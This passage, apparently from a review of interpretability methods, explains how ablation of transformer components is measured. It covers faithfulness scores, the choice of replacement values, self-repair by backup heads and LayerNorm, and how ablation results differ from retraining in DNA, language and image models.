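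faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference of the circuit) / (logit difference of the full network)

Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small by hand. To test it, they replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages over prompts containing three different names, and the circuit scored 87%.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that this score depends heavily on details of the test. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the scores, and ablating at every token position lowered them. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The order of the names and the number of prompts used to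 compute the averages also affected the result. Scores varied widely between prompts even with a fixed method, so a good average score can hide many failures. Seven earlier circuit studies had each used a different combination of settings.

To find out whether one method is correct, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so the true algorithm is known. One of these models reports, at each position in a text, what share of the characters so far are "x". An attention head in this model needs the position of each token. It gets this information directly from the input, and the information is the same for every text. Resample ablation therefore replaces it with an identical copy, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, but zero ablation removes it and the model fails.

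An earlier benchmark tested three search algorithms that used resample ablation but scored them against the circuit required under zero ablation, so they appeared to miss connections. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit required under resample ablation, all three recovered it perfectly. Miller and colleagues concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, while mean ablation suits one who takes that decision as given.

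In Li and Janson's experiments, the choice of replacement value greatly affected the circuits' gaps. They searched for circuits with 1,000 of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small. On the IOI task, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a gap 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Optimal ablation also made the hand-made circuit look much better. With the older replacement values, their search found smaller circuits with gaps 84% to 85% lower than that of the hand-made one. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower. They take this as evidence that misleading inputs had inflated the gaps measured with the older values. That reasoning assumes that the hand-made circuit was nearly right, and the trained constants may have compensated for some of what the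 excluded components do.

Later studies disagree about how serious the problem is. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selected circuits with matched prompts and then tested some of them with mean ablation. On a task about Python documentation, accuracy fell to zero for the circuits from two language models, while one from a third model still scored 0.92. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found no difference between three replacements. Its model had learned from examples in the prompt to add 1 to every sum. Ablating a small group of heads eliminated the off-by-one answers and restored ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value specific to each prompt.

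In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made the broadest comparison of zero and mean ablation, testing five models on six tasks. They ablated the circuits and left the rest of the model intact. The falls in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLPs, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of neurons. The paper's main conclusions were the same under both methods.

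These results are compatible. Li and Subramani ablated a minority of the components and measured only whether the answer was right. A faithfulness test ablates most of the network, so errors from many badly chosen replacements can add up. Its logit difference can also reflect changes too small to alter the answer. *Circuit Condensation* also reports that sensitivity to the choice of replacement seems to grow with the number of connections ablated.

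Some of the accuracy lost when a component is replaced has nothing to do with what the component computes. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers, which process a sequence step by step. They compared mean ablation, which shifts each channel of a block's output, with a scrambled version that applies the same shifts to the wrong channels. Scrambling keeps the size of the disturbance but changes its content. In the smallest model, mean ablation of one block reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the scrambled version reduced it by almost exactly as much (the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points). In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, mean ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the scrambled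 version, so the test can detect an effect of content when there is one.

Where a replacement is made can matter as much as the value used. The outputs of all the attention heads in a layer pass through a shared matrix that mixes them. According to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a natural way to program zero ablation sets numbers to zero after this mixing, which removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with those measured by zeroing each head before the mixing, and the two methods had no heads in common among their five most important.

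### Reasons for keeping zero ablation

Zero ablation remains common despite these results, partly because it needs no reference data. Shah and colleagues use it in their regression method. It also matches pruning, where a deleted head contributes nothing. However, an engineer can usually add a constant to the network's biases with almost no extra computation, so the optimal constant is relevant to pruning too.

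Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, defend zero ablation for studying how models solve mathematics problems. They write a head's output as an average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The average is meaningful when all prompts follow one template, but their problems differ in length, content and stage of reasoning, so they could not construct a suitable reference average. In a pilot test, mean ablation lowered a model's score from about 60 to about 50 both when applied to five heads linked to reasoning and when applied to five heads from the circuit of the model before its reasoning training. They chose zero ablation to see what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely.

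Their first reason is sound, but the pilot test is weak support, because the two groups may have been equally important. The results with zero ablation are also hard to interpret. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score on a set of competition problems from 30.0 to 26.6. Zeroing heads linked to trivia questions lowered the score to zero on this and every other benchmark. Those heads may do something essential, or later layers may only depend on a constant that they supply. Park and colleagues therefore treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

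Li and Subramani also use zero ablation, although they call zero an arbitrary value. They repeat their experiments with mean ablation, which is a better safeguard than arguing for either method.

Another option is to train the network with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, so that later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson point out that training this way produces a different network. Dropout also encourages the network to spread each function over many components, which makes the functions harder to locate.

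### Importance as resistance to any amount of ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) defines importance without choosing a single replacement. A part of a network is unimportant on a given input if no amount of ablation, from slight to complete, changes the output.

Their parts are pieces of weight matrices. They write each matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, and multiply each subcomponent by a number m between 0 and 1:

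m = g + (1 − g)r

Here g is the subcomponent's causal importance on the current input, and r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g = 1, m is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g = 0, m can take any value, including 0. The importances are valid if the network's output stays approximately the same whatever values of r are chosen for all the subcomponents at once.

Partial ablation catches cases that complete ablation misses. Suppose a later layer adds 1 to a component's output and squares the result. If the component outputs −2, the layer computes (−1)² = 1. Complete ablation changes the output to 0, which also gives 1² = 1, so the component looks unimportant. Halving the output to −1 gives (−1 + 1)² = 0, which shows that the layer uses it.

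Testing every value of r is impossible, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample them at random. They train small networks to predict g for each subcomponent and input. One part of the loss penalizes changes in the output under random ablation, and another penalizes high values of g, so that g is high only if the output depends on the subcomponent. At the same time, they train the subcomponents to add up to the original weights. The method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models.

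Under this definition, a subcomponent that supplied the constant 10 in the earlier example would be important on every input, because reducing it would change the output. But optimal ablation would give the subcomponent a gap of zero if it supplied nothing else.

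## How the rest of a frozen network compensates for a missing component

Later parts of the network may change their output after an ablation in a way that restores some of the lost behaviour, however well the researcher chose the replacement value. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within a single forward pass, with every weight fixed, and ends when the ablation ends, unlike the recovery of a pruned network during fine-tuning. Self-repair is possible without weight changes because the existing weights already determine how each component responds to any input, including the unusual inputs an ablation produces.

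### Direct and total effects

Because the residual stream adds up the outputs cᵢ of all the components, the logit of the right next token is, apart from a constant,

logit = w · (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …) / S

where w is a fixed list of weights for that token and S is the scale by which the last LayerNorm divides the stream. The term w·cᵢ/S is the direct effect of component i, meaning the amount it writes straight into the logit. Ablating the component changes this term by some amount D. The logit itself changes by the total effect T, which includes every response of the later components. Then

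self-repair = T − D

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2. With invented values for the rest of the network, the sums could be:

| | Ablated head | Later components | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.5 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
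| Head ablated, later components held fixed | 0 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| Head ablated, later components free to respond | 0 | 1.3 | 13.5 | 14.8 |

Here D is −0.5, T is −0.2 and self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair makes the total effect smaller than the direct effect, even though losing a head can also disrupt components that use its output. The direct effect is still not a better measure of importance in general, because a component that only prepares information for later ones has no direct effect.

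The later components can gain 0.3 in two ways. A component that was writing −0.3 to counteract the head may stop when the head is removed, or a component that was writing nothing may start writing +0.3. The total effect is the same either way.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues found the first known case of such compensation while tracing how GPT-2 Small performs the IOI task (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). Three heads near the end of the model, the name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated these heads, other heads that normally do little copying, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name instead. They also found two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

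In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured how much the backups restore. On their prompts, the intact model favoured the right name by 2.57 logits. Ablating the three name movers lowered this to 2.29, which on its own would suggest that they contribute 11% of the margin. But the same ablation raised the direct effect of the eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate ablations combined.

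Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout caused self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, which ruled dropout out as the general explanation. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one layer at a time, using values from 15 other prompts, and recorded every layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after each ablation.

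In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute more, while the others hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. In the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts, and almost all of that compensation came from the MLPs.

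It is unclear why training would produce this compensation, because a model in normal use never loses a layer. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that still work without them, but they did not test the idea.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this suppression of tokens that the model was already predicting, 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained.

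Self-repair follows from this mechanism. Ablating a name mover weakens the prediction of the name, so the head suppresses it less. To measure this effect on the IOI task, McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and compared each later head's contribution before and after. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. The researchers found that other heads, which had not been lowering the correct name's score, began to raise it through a different mechanism.

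### Self-repair on ordinary text

Specially built prompts might exaggerate self-repair, so Rushing and Nanda looked for it in ordinary text. They resample-ablated single heads in several families of language models, using up to a million tokens for each. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the network restored more than the head had contributed, so the correct next token's logit rose after the ablation.

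Part of the repair involved no later head or MLP. If S′ is LayerNorm's scale after the ablation, and no later component responds, the total effect is

T = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · D

A head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing the head shrinks the stream. S′ is then smaller than S, and LayerNorm amplifies what is left. In the table above, the logit was 15 and D was −0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, then T = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale would therefore explain nearly all of the 0.3 logits of self-repair.

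Rushing and Nanda checked this in Pythia-160M, where a head in the last layer has only LayerNorm after it. For one such head, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, LayerNorm's scale shrank 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and always with zero ablation. For another, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Across many layers and models, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough because they clipped each token's share to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

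They also traced some of the repair to individual neurons in the last MLP. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's role anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did so on different prompts, and many others made small changes that largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

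Rushing and Nanda suggested a reason to expect this compensation. If the residual stream holds a draft prediction and each layer corrects some of its remaining error, a later head can make corrections that an earlier head did not. Some observations fit this idea. The backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text when nothing is ablated, and some heads write less when a copy of their own output is added to their input. But induction heads and previous-token heads did not seem to have substitutes, although Rushing and Nanda call that evidence anecdotal.

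### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes a simpler account, in which a later unit responds in proportion to how much of the earlier signal is missing. Most ablation experiments cannot test this because they only compare the network with and without the component. The paper instead varies the signal in steps.

Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two neurons, called the core. Replacing the core neurons' values with their values on the partner statement reduced the verdict's strength by 53% to 57%.

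Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Write m for their midpoint and Δ for a′ − a. The researchers set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − ½λΔ

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it does not distinguish the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value. Any replacement value v corresponds to a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ. For example, suppose that a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zero ablation of the true statement then has a dose of −2, which is well beyond a full swap. If the average over all statements is 2, mean ablation has a dose of 0. For another pair with activations of 2.5 and 2.3, the same average gives a dose of −4. Resample ablation has a dose near 1 if the other input happens to be true as well, and near −1 if it is false. One ablation method can therefore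 apply a very different dose to each prompt, which may explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw. The team did not test this on ordinary text.

They next measured what each later unit r contributes at a given dose. With the core held at that dose, they replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose. The contribution Eᵣ is the resulting fall in the margin between the right and wrong verdicts, so it is negative if the unit works against the right one. Within the range from −1 to 1, they describe it by a straight line:

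Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

ownᵣ is the part of a neuron's contribution that comes from sources other than the core's signal, and the slope γᵣ measures how the contribution responds to that signal. One neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B has ownᵣ = −0.39 and γᵣ = −0.40. For this neuron, the line gives a contribution of −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at the midpoint and about zero after a full swap. The neuron never starts to support the verdict, which benefits only because the negative contribution shrinks.

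Of the 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which the paper calls counterweights, and positive for 16, which it calls relays because they pass the signal on. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where they explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The median error was 9% of a unit's range.

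This is good evidence of a gradual response but weaker evidence of a straight line. The count of 68 comes from a test of the slopes, not straightness. A curve through the same three doses predicted the new ones with about a sixth of the line's squared error, although it barely changed the slopes. For most units the response levels off beyond a full swap, so the line does not describe many ordinary ablations. The team chose these units because their weights raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie", so the 52 to 16 split is weak evidence about networks in general.

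The IOI task provided a test on components that other researchers had chosen. The team varied the dose of signal in two of GPT-2 Small's name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and five of those were backup name movers. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next. The other negative name mover had a curved response, which became straight when the team held the copy-suppression head at the same dose as the two name movers.

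### Recruited backup or released opposition

The paper concludes that the rest of the network was already opposing the component's signal, and that ablation reduces this opposition rather than activating a backup. If part of the signal is removed, a backup should do nothing until most of the signal is gone, whereas existing opposition should weaken steadily from the start. Results from intermediate levels of removal favour the steady response for the units tested.

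However, a unit with a negative slope need not oppose the behaviour in the intact network. A unit with ownᵣ = 0.6 and γᵣ = −0.6 contributes nothing at λ = 1 and 0.6 at λ = 0, so it fits the line perfectly but still looks like a dormant backup. Five of the eight backup name movers have negative slopes, yet Gong and colleagues found that the eight together already support the right name in the intact model. "Backup" therefore remains a fair description of their role, even if no switch is involved. The paper also acknowledges that its account would not cover a unit that does not respond to the signal in the intact network and activates only under ablation.

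The earlier findings still matter because the line describes the strength of a unit's response but not its mechanism. Copy suppression explains the steepest slope on the IOI task, and the anti-erasure neurons act to offset the change. LayerNorm remains a separate cause. Its rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three units the team audited, but those experiments swapped one natural value for another. Deleting a component is more likely to shrink the residual stream, as it did in Rushing and Nanda's experiments.

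How the network compensates affects what an ablation reveals about the intact network. Suppose that ablating a head with a direct effect of 1 lowers the logit by only 0.3. If a later neuron had been subtracting 0.7 in response to the head, then the head's net contribution is 0.3, and the direct effect overstates it. If a backup adds 0.7 only when the head is missing, then the head was contributing the full 1, and the ablation understates its contribution.

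### Finding backups by ablating twice

A perfectly dormant backup is invisible to any test that examines one component at a time in the intact network. Gong and colleagues prove this with an example like the following. Let q be 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it is missing, let b be the activation of a backup, and let the output be

q + (1 − q)b

When q = 1, the output is 1 regardless of b, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero, as it would be for a component with no connection to the output. When q = 0, the output equals b, so ablating the backup removes the output.

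Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore ablates every candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a chosen set of components. Its score is

growth = size of the effect after removal − size of the effect before

The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in all the logits, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. This measure ignores any shift that is equal for all tokens, which would not alter the predictions. The difference between a candidate's effect with the set removed and its effect with the set intact captures every interaction between the candidate and the set, without a separate test of each combination. Measuring this difference for the 141 heads of GPT-2 Small that are not main name movers takes 284 evaluations.

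Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and checked how highly each method ranked the eight known backups. The score below is the probability that a random backup ranks above a random non-backup head, so random ranking would score 0.5.

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
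| Growth in the ablation effect | 0.941 |

The third method does worse than the fourth because it also picks out heads that were already important before the removal. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but gave a score of only 0.40, so the method detects backups for these particular heads rather than a general response to damage. Holding LayerNorm's scale fixed raised the score to 0.983. The ranking still mixes other heads in with the known backups, which are only 8 of the 141 candidates, and its average precision was 0.557 out of 1.

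Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair by removing the name movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their intact outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight known backups and 0.27 when they held random heads. The list of known backups may therefore omit some heads that compensate.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, growth correlated positively with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The team also tried the method on the induction heads of eight other models. In all eight, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

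The method requires a researcher to know which components to remove first. It also misses counterweights. A neuron that subtracts 0.7 in response to a head has a large ablation effect while the head is present and none once the head is removed, so the neuron's growth is negative. On the IOI task, the method therefore misses the kind of head that accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

### Interpreting a small ablation effect

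A small ablation effect means that this trained network can produce nearly the same output without the component, on the inputs tested and with the replacement value used. The component may still have been active in the intact network. A large direct effect alongside a small total effect suggests self-repair. Holding the later heads and MLPs at their intact outputs then shows how much of the difference between the two effects they cause, and holding LayerNorm's scale fixed shows how much is due to rescaling. If the direct effect is small too, the component may still be a dormant backup, or may pass information to later components that can also get it elsewhere. Only ablating it together with other components can reveal either case.

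Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited harm to the search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when ablation understates their effects, although borderline components may end up on the wrong side of the cut-off. McGrath and colleagues are more worried about automated searches that ablate components in order of their total effect, since that order partly reflects how well the network compensates. An engineer can rely on a small measured effect when deleting a single head, but not when deleting many heads together.

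## Studies that ablate and retrain the same component

The ablation loss gap is L′(w) − L, and the gap from retraining is L′(v) − L. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the loss of the intact network and leaves

L′(w) − L′(v)

L′(w) and L′(v) are losses of the same reduced network, L′(w) with the weights left over from the full network and L′(v) with weights trained for the reduced one. If training always found the best weights, L′(v) could never be above L′(w), because training could have chosen w. Ablation would then always show at least as large an effect on the training loss as retraining. This assumes that the replacement value is zero or a constant that the reduced network's own biases could supply. Self-repair lowers L′(w), which would narrow the difference but could not reverse it.

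In the earlier model with two correlated inputs, removing one weight raises the loss by 1 without retraining and by 1 − r² with retraining. Ablation alone therefore overstates the effect measured after retraining by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), which is about 5 at r = 0.9 and 50 at r = 0.99.

Few studies measure both quantities for the same component of a real network. The most careful comparison is Tian's study of DNA sequences.

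### Removing long-range blocks from a DNA labeler

Tian's networks read sequences of 4,096 positions along a chromosome and label each position with which of two populations it came from. A simulator produced most of the data by mixing two populations for 30 generations. The inherited segments are long, so the label changes only 0.29 times per sequence on average, and most sequences have the same label throughout. For a test on real data, Tian spliced together human chromosome sequences (haplotypes) from the public 1000 Genomes collection.

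The network is a stack of dilated convolutions, which read positions spaced apart instead of neighbouring ones. A filter with five weights and a dilation of d, applied at position t, reads positions t − 2d, t − d, t, t + d and t + 2d. The dilation doubles with each of the nine blocks, from 1 to 256. An initial convolution covers 5 positions and each block adds 4d, so a network with one block covers 9 positions and the full network covers 2,049. Designers call this span the receptive field and usually take it to be all the context the network can use.

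Each block adds its result to the data passing through it:

h ← h + f(h)

Deleting f leaves h unchanged, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a replacement value other than zero. Deleting the last eight blocks also leaves the architecture of a one-block network, so ablation and retraining can test the same reduced network.

Across five levels of difficulty on the simulated genomes, ablating the eight blocks lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3511, while training without them lowered it by 0.0423, so the effect of ablation was 8.3 times as large. On the real haplotypes, the drops were 0.2919 and 0.0181, a ratio of 16.1. Guessing would label 50% of the real positions correctly, while the full network labeled 87% correctly, the ablated network 58% and the retrained network 85%.

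### How normalization carries information along the sequence

A network that sees only nine positions should not be able to reach 85%, because each position carries very little evidence. The extra information comes through the normalization layers. They use the same formula as LayerNorm in GPT-2:

zₜ = γ(xₜ − μ)/σ + β

LayerNorm computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over a single token's activations. Tian's main network computes them over 8 channels at all 4,096 positions, so every position's output depends on the whole sequence.

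The effect of any one distant activation is tiny. Write |S| for the number of activations in the set, which is 32,768 here, and x̂ for an activation after subtracting μ and dividing by σ. For two different activations s and t, the derivative is

∂zₜ/∂xₛ = −(γ/σ)(1 + x̂ₜx̂ₛ)/|S|

This is roughly 1/30,000 of xₜ's effect on its own output. But adding the same constant to every activation raises μ by that constant and leaves zₜ unchanged, so the effects of all the other activations must sum to exactly minus the direct effect. An analyst who varied one position at a time could easily dismiss these effects, even though together they are as large as the direct one.

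The path is useful when labels rarely change, because the average over the sequence then reveals which label is more common. Tian tested this on an artificial task whose best possible accuracy can be calculated. With 0.09 label changes per sequence, the best possible accuracy is about 0.548 for a predictor that sees 9 positions and 0.976 for one that sees the whole sequence. A one-block network with normalization along the sequence reached 0.967.

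Tian uses this to explain the large ratio. Each block contains two normalization layers, so deleting eight blocks also deletes most of the places where the average enters the network. The frozen weights cannot extract the average from the remaining normalization layers, whereas a network trained with one block learns to do so. The contribution measured by ablation therefore includes the loss of information that a smaller network can get without the deleted blocks.

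### Changing only the normalization

To test the explanation, Tian repeated the experiment with five kinds of normalization, keeping the task, seeds and data the same. Batch normalization averages along the sequence during training but uses stored constants afterwards, so it carries no information about the sequence being labeled. The losses in accuracy at one level of difficulty were:

| Normalization | Averages over | Carries sequence-wide information | Ablation | Retraining | Ratio |
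|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | no | 0.4249 | 0.3740 | 1.1 |
| Per position | channels | no | 0.4371 | 0.3741 | 1.2 |
| Batch | batch and positions, then constants | no | 0.4662 | 0.3687 | 1.3 |
| Instance | positions | yes | 0.4165 | 0.0424 | 9.8 |
| Group | channels and positions | yes | 0.4099 | 0.0452 | 9.1 |

The ratio is at least 9.1 in every row where the normalization carries sequence-wide information and at most 1.3 in the others. Nothing else differs between the rows, so the normalization must cause the gap. Tian attributes the small disagreement in the first three rows to ordinary adaptation in the retrained network and compensation in the ablated one.

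However, the table is stronger evidence about the retrained networks than about the ablated ones. The losses from ablation are similar in every row, and only the losses from retraining change. With per-position normalization, the full network scored 0.951, the retrained one-block network 0.577 and the ablated one 0.514. Random guessing would have lost 0.451, only 1.2 times the loss from retraining, so the ratio of the two losses could hardly have been higher in that row. The experiment shows that a small network can do without the long-range blocks if its normalization covers the sequence. It is less clear why the frozen network fails, because deleting eight of nine blocks leaves it close to guessing with either kind of normalization. A more direct test would delete the convolutions but keep the averages available to the frozen network.

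### Disagreement about harder tasks

The two methods also give different answers about when the blocks matter. Tian varied the difficulty by changing how much the two populations differ genetically. This experiment removed only the blocks with dilations of 8 or more, leaving a receptive field of 33 positions, and measured the share of the full network's above-chance accuracy that remained.

The surviving share measured by ablation fell from 79% on the easiest task to 28% on the hardest, which suggests that harder tasks depend much more on distant positions. The share measured by retraining fell only from 97% to 90%. Averaged over the difficulty levels, the share was 53% with ablation and 93% with retraining. The ablation result also varied much more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, compared with 2 for retraining.

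The evidence is limited to three seeds per result, and Tian treats the surviving share under ablation as only a rough value. The real data cover one chromosome and one pair of populations. All the tasks involve labeling sequences, and the effect requires labels that stay the same over long stretches. When Tian raised the average number of label changes from 0.29 to 9.89 per sequence, the loss from retraining without the blocks rose from 0.045 to 0.169, so ablation could not overstate that loss by as much. The problem also depends on the architecture, and only two of the 13 published sequence-labeling models that Tian checked had normalization of this kind.

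Ablation and retraining measure different things, so Tian does not conclude that retraining is always better. The frozen network loses 0.35 of its accuracy without the blocks, but that loss is not the benefit of designing a network with long-range blocks. Tian suggests repeating the experiment with per-position normalization, which takes one more training run. If the conclusion changes, the ablation was measuring more than the blocks' contribution.

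### A memory module in language and image models

Ordinary transformers normalize each token separately, so they don't have the path that Tian found. But experiments with a component called Engram show that ablation and retraining can still give different estimates of a component's contribution in a language model. Engram uses the last two or three tokens to look up vectors in a large table, then adds them to the residual stream, scaled by a gate between 0 and 1.

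*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), which introduced Engram, compared two language models with 26.7 billion parameters, each trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One had a memory table with 5.7 billion parameters. The other had 17 more expert subnetworks instead. In a separate test, the researchers switched the memory off in a trained model. The results for two benchmarks were:

| | TriviaQA | C3 |
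|---|---|---|
| Score when trained with the memory | 50.7 | 63.6 |
| Score when trained without it | 48.8 | 60.1 |
| Share of score kept when trained without it | 96% | 94% |
| Share of score kept when switched off after training | 29% | 93% |

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ablation suggests that the memory is essential, while retraining suggests that it helps only a little. This is probably because the model trained with the memory stored many facts there, while the model trained without it stored most of them elsewhere. On C3, a Chinese reading comprehension test, the two methods nearly agree. The passage supplies much of the necessary information, so the model relies less on stored facts. C3 is also multiple choice, so an ablated model can still get some answers right by guessing.

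The extra experts gave the retrained model other capacity in place of the memory, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the memory. It still shows that the size of the disagreement depends on the task as well as the component.

In an image generator, the two methods disagreed about whether the memory was useful at all. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, added Engram to a transformer that produces a picture as a sequence of 256 tokens. They scored the pictures by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Switching the memory off in a trained model worsened FID from 4.89 to 115.09. Yet a model trained without the memory had a better FID than any of the models trained with it: 2.02, compared with 2.43 for the model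 used in the ablation. (The second pair of scores used 50,000 images and the first 10,000, so the two pairs are not on the same scale.)

The memory therefore looks indispensable under ablation but slightly harmful under retraining. The retraining result again partly reflects the wider transformer that replaced the memory to keep the total parameter count similar.

Similarly, a trained model depends on the particular numbers in its memory table, but a model can learn to work with almost any fixed numbers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the table in a trained model with random numbers, the token that the model had previously ranked first fell to an average rank of 1,313 out of 4,096. When they instead trained a model with a random table that never changed, FID worsened by only 0.10, and another measure of image quality improved.

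Few language-model studies measure both effects. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) is more typical. It ablates components of models with fewer than a billion parameters without retraining, and warns that zeroing a component "is not equivalent to training an architecture without that component". Xu and colleagues measured both effects in pruning experiments that removed much more of the model. Deleting half of the layers crippled the model, but a model with half the layers matched the intact one when they trained it from scratch on somewhat more text. The copying experiments of Şahin and colleagues suggest a similar difference, although ablation and training did not target exactly the same component.

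### Ensembles that make ablation replace retraining

Ablation can substitute for retraining if researchers design the network for it. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) asked how a generated image would change if one source of training data, such as an artist, had never existed. Retraining would require a new model for every source.

The study used diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, using a network to estimate the noise at each step. It replaced the single network with an ensemble of several, each trained on a different part of the data, and averaged their estimates. Ablating one network means averaging only the estimates of the others.

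A binary code determines which members train on each source. With four members, the first two train on a source with the code 1100, and the first and third train on one with the code 1010. Ablating the first two members completely removes the influence of the 1100 source, because the other two never trained on its data.

Each source has its own code, and all codes contain the same number of ones, so ablating every member trained on source A never removes every member trained on another source B. If it did, B's members would all be among A's. Since both sources have equally many members, the two sets would be identical, and A and B would have the same code.

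With n members and half of the digits set to one, the number of codes grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ, so the number of members needed grows only logarithmically with the number of sources. Eleven members are enough for 384 sources, and 23 are enough for a million. But generating each image takes longer because every member has to run.

Dai and Gifford first compared ablation with retraining by removing each of ten classes of images in turn, such as all images of one handwritten digit. They then counted how often the model still generated images of the removed class. The count fell by similar amounts under ablation and retraining.

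They then tested single training images, using ensembles of 16 members and sets of 384 small images. For comparison, they trained 385 ordinary models, one on the full set and 384 that each left out a different image. All 385 started from the same weights and saw the examples in the same order.

Dai and Gifford compared ablation and retraining indirectly, by checking each against visual similarity, because an ensemble and an ordinary model generate different images. For each generated image, they listed the eight training pictures that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most, then checked whether the lists shared a picture. The lists overlapped in 272 of 1,024 cases with ablation and 283 with retraining. Random lists would overlap in about 159 cases, with a standard deviation of 12. On the other dataset, the counts were 296 with ablation and 306 with retraining.

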